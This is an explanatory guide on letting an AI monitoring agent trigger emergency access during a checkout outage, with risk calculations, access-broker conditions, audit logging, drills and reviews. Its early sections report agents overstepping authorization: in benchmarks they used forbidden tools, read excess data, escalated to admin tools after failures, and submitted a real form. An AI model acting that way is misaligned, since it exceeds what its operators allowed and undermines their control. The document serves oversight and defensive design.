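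In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization (Rai). Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks. In remarks quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), Jain described a tradeoff between keeping a model within its scope and making sure it doesn't give up as soon as a task "hits friction". A company wants both from an agent during an outage.

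The press reports give no test results for the model, so how often it oversteps is unknown, but they say it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. A company that lets its agent activate emergency rights should therefore approve a particular version of the model, and decide again when it installs a new one.

Two benchmarks from later in the year do give rates. Zhang and colleagues ran four models on 286 simulated office and personal tasks, and the agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Agents overstepped about as often when the action would do direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%), so the retailer can't assume that an agent will be more careful when the stakes are higher. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions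 planted in their material (17.6%), so many oversteps would remain even with protection against planted instructions.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. The most capable of the 13 models tested overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, although 86% of the tasks analyzed had at least one run that succeeded without overstepping. Models that overstepped less also completed fewer tasks. The researchers built a tempting shortcut into every task and describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate for ordinary use. Most violations consisted of reading more data than the task allowed, which Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, did in 54% of tasks. Its rates for the violations more relevant to an emergency route were lower, at 19% for using a forbidden tool and 20% for continuing beyond the intended time.

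A failure can lead an agent to take more authority. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a small model tried one ordinary tool for enrolling a student, met a temporary service failure, and switched to an administrative tool that skipped the usual rules. It had not tried the other ordinary tools. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a deployed agent that responded to successive technical failures with more privileged operations, without an attacker's involvement. The last operation failed because the agent lacked administrator permissions.

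Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* reports a better outcome, in which an unreleased Anthropic model stopped an attack when it recognized that the target was a real organization, not a simulation. Anthropic called this encouraging but wanted more tests. In another test, a model meant to fill in a practice government form submitted the real one after the practice version either failed to open or closed by accident.

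The retailer's agent works under tighter conditions than most of these agents. Its task is narrow, nobody asks it to attack anything, and its limits are set in the access system as well as in its instructions. But in both benchmarks, the researchers deliberately left a forbidden action available. A company that gives its agent the emergency route also makes a forbidden action available, when the ordinary method has failed. The agent's situation that night would resemble the tests more than usual. None of this evidence measures how often an agent would misuse an emergency route, so a company has to consider how much misuse it could tolerate.

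### A break-even calculation

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The duty manager's roles took effect at 02:27, and customers could pay again six minutes later. If the agent's rights had taken effect at 02:15 and its repair had taken equally long, it would have restored checkout at 02:21, saving 12 minutes. Suppose that each minute costs the retailer $1,000, and that the emergency is real in 90% of the cases in which the agent opens the route. The expected gain each time is then

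0.9 × 12 × $1,000 = $10,800.

Let q be the share of activations that end in misuse, whether by the agent or by someone who has deceived it, and let C be the cost of one misuse. The route loses money when q exceeds the break-even rate of $10,800 ÷ C.

| Cost of one misuse | Break-even rate of misuse |
|---|---|
| $5 million, if the agent has broad rights | 0.216%, or about 1 activation in 463 |
| $500,000 | 2.16%, or about 1 in 46 |
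| $50,000, if the rights are narrow and reversible | 21.6%, or more than 1 in 5 |

If emergency access gave the agent broad rights, the agent would have to be far more reliable than the evidence above could establish, whereas with narrow rights the retailer would still gain even if one activation in six went wrong. Narrowing the rights raises the failure rate the retailer can tolerate a hundredfold, which is a bigger improvement than it could plausibly get by choosing a better model.

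The calculation omits several factors, most of which weaken the case for letting the agent trigger emergency access itself. It assumes that a misused activation still brings the average benefit. If it brings none, the threshold for narrow rights falls from 21.6% to 17.8%, while the threshold for broad rights hardly changes. The calculation also assumes that false alarms do no harm, although an unnecessary restart interrupts customers.

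The assumed saving of 12 minutes is also optimistic. In the earlier example of urgent requests at night, an agent that could act after 5 minutes would do so 18 times a year, and in 15 of those cases an engineer would have answered within the next ten minutes. With an average saving of four minutes, the gain per use falls to $3,600, and the thresholds fall to 7.2% for narrow rights and about 1 in 1,389 for broad ones. The yearly gain would be about $65,000 before misuse, and the retailer would have to pay for the monitor and the broker from that amount.

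The calculation also assumes that misuse happens by chance. An attacker who learns about the route can trigger it on purpose, as often as the retailer allows, so a rate measured in quiet months is a poor guide to a month with an attack. An average also doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. A company that could not survive a $5 million loss should not accept even a small chance of it in return for a few thousand dollars at a time. Some of the harm, such as exposed customer data, falls on people who gain little from the shorter outage.

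The retailer could not show from experience that an agent with broad rights is safe enough. To be 95% confident that the misuse rate is below 1 in 463, it would need about 1,400 activations without misuse, which would take 77 years at 18 a year. For a threshold of 21.6%, it would need only 13, which would take less than nine months. The retailer would have to restart the count with each new version of the model.

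### Conditions for the checkout repair

These figures and the possibility of staged emergencies are good reasons to keep the full route for people. For most faults, the agent should call a person. For the checkout repair, limited self-activation is defensible if the outage is expensive and the broker offers the repair as one fixed action. The broker could require that

- the payment system has recorded failed payments for at least five minutes,
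- the broker itself reads 300 of 300 connections in use,
- the paging system has called both engineers and neither has answered,
- no agent has changed or restarted checkout in the past 24 hours,
- nobody has used this emergency action in the past 24 hours,
- no person has taken over the repair.

If all of these conditions are met at 02:15, the agent can trigger the action. The broker raises the limit to 500, restarts checkout once and pages the duty manager, who still has to check the result. The agent never receives a credential, so it can't use the emergency access for anything else. If any condition fails, the agent can only keep calling people.

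The retailer should first run the arrangement for a few months without letting the broker act. Each time the conditions are met, the broker would record what it would have done, and the engineers could compare that with the repair they chose. This would show how often the conditions are met without a real emergency, and whether the agent picks the right repair, before either mistake can interrupt a customer's payment.

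## Logging, reviewing and testing the arrangement

A trial run like this, or an ordinary repair, is useful only if the engineers can later reconstruct what happened. After the repair at 02:10, the agent's program has a log of its commands, Google has a record of the approval, and the database has an entry for a changed setting. Existing audit methods often capture such isolated events without consistently showing who delegated the work or what the user intended, according to *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft proposal for internet engineers (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026).

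### The complete record of one repair

The retailer can link these pieces by attaching the grant's identifier to each one. The record below assumes that the broker made both changes. The times after 02:13 and the version numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The monitoring agent's own identity, and the identifier of that night's session | Login system |
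| Version | Instructions 14, tools 6, and the exact model | The program that runs the agent |
| Person it acted for | The owner of checkout, who wrote its standing instruction | Agent register |
| Request | 02:10, raise the limit from 300 to 500 and restart checkout once, 20 minutes | Elevation system |
| Evidence | 300 of 300 connections in use | Database counter |
| Approver | The on-call engineer, 02:13 | Elevation system |
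| Rights given | Two broker actions, each once, until 02:33 | Broker |
| First write | 02:14, limit changed from 300 to 500 | Broker and database |
| Second write | 02:15, checkout restarted | Broker and cloud platform |
| Result | Customers could pay again at 02:19 | Payment system |
| Actual end of access | The agent's program ended the grant at 02:29, and the broker refused a test write at 02:30 | Broker |

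The test write in the last row is the final step of the clean-up described earlier. An ordinary program should assemble the record and store it where no agent can change it.

Australia's cyber security agency now recommends several of these items. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Identity and access management* (2026) advises giving each agent a unique identity and keeping a register of its owner, purpose, credentials, tools, permissions and, optionally, model version. The agency's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) adds that organizations should centrally log all of an agent's tool calls, external requests and outputs in enough detail for an investigation. That control doesn't mention the approver or when access actually ended, so a company could follow it and still be unable to show who allowed a change.

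### Gaps in the logs of Microsoft and Google

In April 2026 Microsoft listed as a known issue that Entra's audit logs did not distinguish agent identities from other identities. An agent's action looked like any other program's, so a reviewer had to look up the account's number to find out what kind of account it was.

Microsoft appears to have fixed this in part. By May, it had documented an "agentType" field, which shows whether an agent was involved, and another field that identifies the agent's blueprint. Neither field identifies the approval behind a change. The September documentation for Microsoft's cloud in China still describes both fields. However, a June Microsoft FAQ repeats that audit logs don't distinguish agents "by default", and adds that the separate log of requests to Microsoft Graph doesn't either. A program that reads the audit log through Graph must also specifically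 request two of the agentType values, including the one for user accounts that belong to agents. A builder can check what gets logged by having an agent make a harmless change in the directory and looking at the resulting entry.

GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes one field that marks the actor as an agent and another that links the event to the agent's session, so a reviewer can trace a change to the work that produced it. Administrators can view 180 days of this activity.

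In Google's cloud, different parts of the record disappear at different times.

| Record | How long Google keeps it |
|---|---|
| The grant in Privileged Access Manager | 30 days after it ends |
| Log of grants and of changes to settings and access policy | 400 days, which customers cannot change |
| Log of reads, and of writes to stored data | Nothing by default for most services. Once switched on, 30 days, or any period from 1 day to 10 years within a project |

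According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, the log of reads and data writes is off by default, except for the data-analysis service BigQuery, because it can grow very large. With the default settings, Google would record that the agent changed a database setting, but not that it overwrote a file in a storage bucket or read a configuration file containing a password. The retailer should switch on this log for every system its agents can reach.

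It should also extend Google Cloud's 30-day retention period for that log. Google notes that retailers often have to keep logs for at least a year, with 90 days immediately available. No agent should be able to request permission to change the retention period, because shortening it to one day would in effect delete logs.

Google's status for a grant can also mislead. When a grant ends, Privileged Access Manager removes only the policy entries that nobody has edited by other means, according to Google Cloud's *View grants in Privileged Access Manager*, so an edited entry can remain in force. Google checks for edits every five minutes and may miss one that somebody makes and reverses between checks. The 400-day log records changes to access policy, so a reviewer can search it for edits made during the grant.

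### Seven measures of failure

A record describes one repair. To see whether the whole arrangement is getting worse, the retailer can calculate a few measures each month.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of standing write access | Accounts that can make changes without a request | It looks like zero if the company counts agents and forgets the broker |
| Share of requests approved | Approvers who agree to everything, or an agent that asks for too much | A high share is also what good requests produce |
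| Median decision time | Approvers who don't read, or who take so long that people avoid asking | It hides slow answers at night |
| Grants never used | Requests filed too early or answered too late | Leaving a grant unused is correct if the fault has gone |
| Rights granted but not used | Roles that are too broad | The right to undo a change goes unused on a good night |
| Repeat extensions | Grants that are too short, or an agent holding on to access | Automatic renewals may not appear as requests |
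| Emergency uses per month | A normal route that is too slow | Zero may mean that engineers have kept standing access |

The median response time can hide delays on the requests that matter most. If engineers answer 57 of a day's 60 requests in two minutes and take 25 minutes to answer the three that arrive at night, the median is still two minutes. The retailer should report night-time response times separately, along with the slowest response.

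Monthly counts are also hard to interpret when emergencies are rare. The retailer in the earlier example opened its emergency route 3 times a year, an average of 0.25 times a month. If these emergencies occur independently, the chance of two or more in a given month is 1 − e^(−0.25) × (1 + 0.25), or about 2.6%. Over twelve months, the chance of at least one such month is about 27%. One month with two emergencies is therefore weak evidence that something has changed, although the retailer should still review both.

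The measures also affect each other. Halving the length of every grant reduces the hours of elevated access, but some repairs will then need a second request, so no manager should have a target for just one measure. The retailer should read the approval share together with the results of the planted requests described earlier.

### Four drills

The measures depend on which events occur, so the emergency route may go untested in a year with few incidents. The retailer can test it deliberately on a copy of the checkout system that customers don't use. The time limits below are suggestions.

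| Drill | What the testers do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke a grant during a write | An agent sets the test database's connection limit to its current value once a second. An engineer revokes the grant | The broker refuses the next write. With a temporary role, no write succeeds more than 7 minutes later. The write in progress is either complete or undone |
| Let a grant expire during a long operation | Two minutes before expiry, an agent asks to begin a restart that the testers have slowed to 15 minutes. They then override the refusal | The agent's program refuses at first. After the override, the broker finishes the restart and accepts nothing more from the agent |
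| Make all approvers unreachable | Nobody who can approve answers the agent's request | The duty manager has temporary rights within 20 minutes, the alarm reaches someone else, and the agent gets no rights |
| Take the elevation system down | The testers block their own access to the login system, the elevation system and the broker | Someone on the emergency list makes a harmless change within 30 minutes. The alarm goes off and a log records her commands |

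In the revocation drill, testers should record the first refusal and the last successful write. The first refusal doesn't prove that access has ended, because while a policy change spreads, one server may refuse a command and another may accept the next. Testers should keep attempting writes until none has succeeded for ten minutes.

In the expiry drill, the testers slow the restart so that it outlasts the propagation delay.

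Testing with the approvers unreachable can reveal configuration faults as well as silenced phones. Microsoft describes one such fault in Entra. If every top administrator needs approval to activate the role, and the list of approvers is empty or contains only people who have left, Entra falls back on administrators whose roles are already active. There are none, so nobody can approve anything and the directory is locked. The testers should check that every listed approver still has a working account.

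When testers take the elevation system down, they should block several systems at once. AWS offers a backup path for outages of its login service, IAM Identity Center, but that path still depends on the company's own login provider and part of AWS's access system. A drill that blocked only Identity Center could therefore succeed even if a wider outage would lock the company out. AWS also warns that companies must set up the backup path beforehand, because the outage may prevent anyone from creating it.

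Microsoft advises telling security monitoring staff that a test is under way. They may then ignore the alarm, so a tester has to confirm that it arrived.

### How often to test emergency access

Official advice on frequency varies.

| Source | When to test |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least every 90 days, after a change in IT staff, and when the company's Entra subscriptions change |
| Australian Signals Directorate | When the company sets up the emergency method, after every fundamental change to its infrastructure, and after every change of an emergency account's credentials |

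AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* recommends periodic tests as part of incident and disaster exercises but sets no interval. The Australian minimum could leave years between tests if little changes. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that a company that doesn't test may discover in a crisis that the credentials have expired, the account is disabled or the alerts don't work.

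A rough calculation supports the shorter interval. Suppose the emergency account breaks once every two years, at a random time, and only a test reveals the fault. The fault then lasts, on average, half the time between tests. The account is therefore broken about 6% of the time with tests every 90 days (45 of 730 days), compared with 25% with yearly tests.

The Australian Signals Directorate's manual recommends disabling privileged access after 45 days without use. An emergency account used only in quarterly tests would be disabled halfway between them. Microsoft says emergency credentials should be exempt from automatic clean-up, so a company that follows both recommendations needs an exception to the 45-day rule.

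The retailer should repeat the revocation and expiry drills every quarter and whenever it changes the agent's program or the broker, because the drills depend more on those two than on the emergency account.

### Reviewing an emergency use

The person who used the emergency route can't judge its use. Microsoft recommends preparing a review team in advance. At the retailer, the team could be the system's owner and a security engineer who took no part in the repair. If an agent was involved, its human owner should also attend the review. An agent may help search the logs, but the reviewers should read the original entries behind any conclusion they draw.

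The security engineer saves the logs the same night. The reviewers meet within two working days, while people still remember why they acted, and finish within two weeks, before Google deletes the grant. They answer these questions:

1. Was this a drill, a real emergency or misuse?
2. Why could the normal route not do the job?
3. Which commands ran, and did the repair need each of them?
4. What did the agents do or recommend in the meantime?
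5. When did the access actually end, and did someone replace any emergency credentials?
6. What would have made the emergency route unnecessary?

Logs may not answer all of a reviewer's questions about emergency access. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that actions under an emergency account can't be traced directly to a person, and that the system may not log them at all. The directorate wants organizations to document who used the account, why, and what they did. The user should write this down as soon as the emergency is over. AWS recommends linking every emergency request to an incident, so that access without an incident triggers an alert.

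The reviewers of the night when the duty manager repaired checkout would find that the emergency was real, that the two commands matched the runbook, and that she ended the grant at 02:43. The normal route failed because neither engineer answered. The retailer already has an entitlement for this repair, so it needs another approver or a better way to wake the engineers.

Repeated emergency access for the same problem may mean that an entitlement is missing. Suppose engineers use the emergency route twice in 90 days to clear a full disk on the search server. The server's owner can write a role that allows only the commands logged on those occasions, and name approvers who are available when the role is needed. If engineers still use the emergency route for full disks the following month, the new role is too narrow or takes too long to obtain.

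The conversion shouldn't be automatic. AWS describes users who misuse emergency access because a direct change is easier than the company's release process. An entitlement would authorize that shortcut, when the company should fix the release process instead. Similarly, the search server may only need a larger disk.

### What an outsider should ask for

An outside assessor should choose the examples herself, so that the company can't present only its best ones. She could ask the company to

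- produce the complete record of a change she has picked from last month's database log,
- list every account that can change production without a request, including the broker's,
- compare the agent register with the accounts that actually exist,
- show how many planted harmful requests the approvers caught,
- revoke a test grant while she times the last successful write,
- show when staff last tested the emergency account and what they had to repair,
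- show the review of the latest emergency use and what the company changed because of it,
- have an agent try to edit a log, approve its own request and open the full emergency route, all of which should fail.
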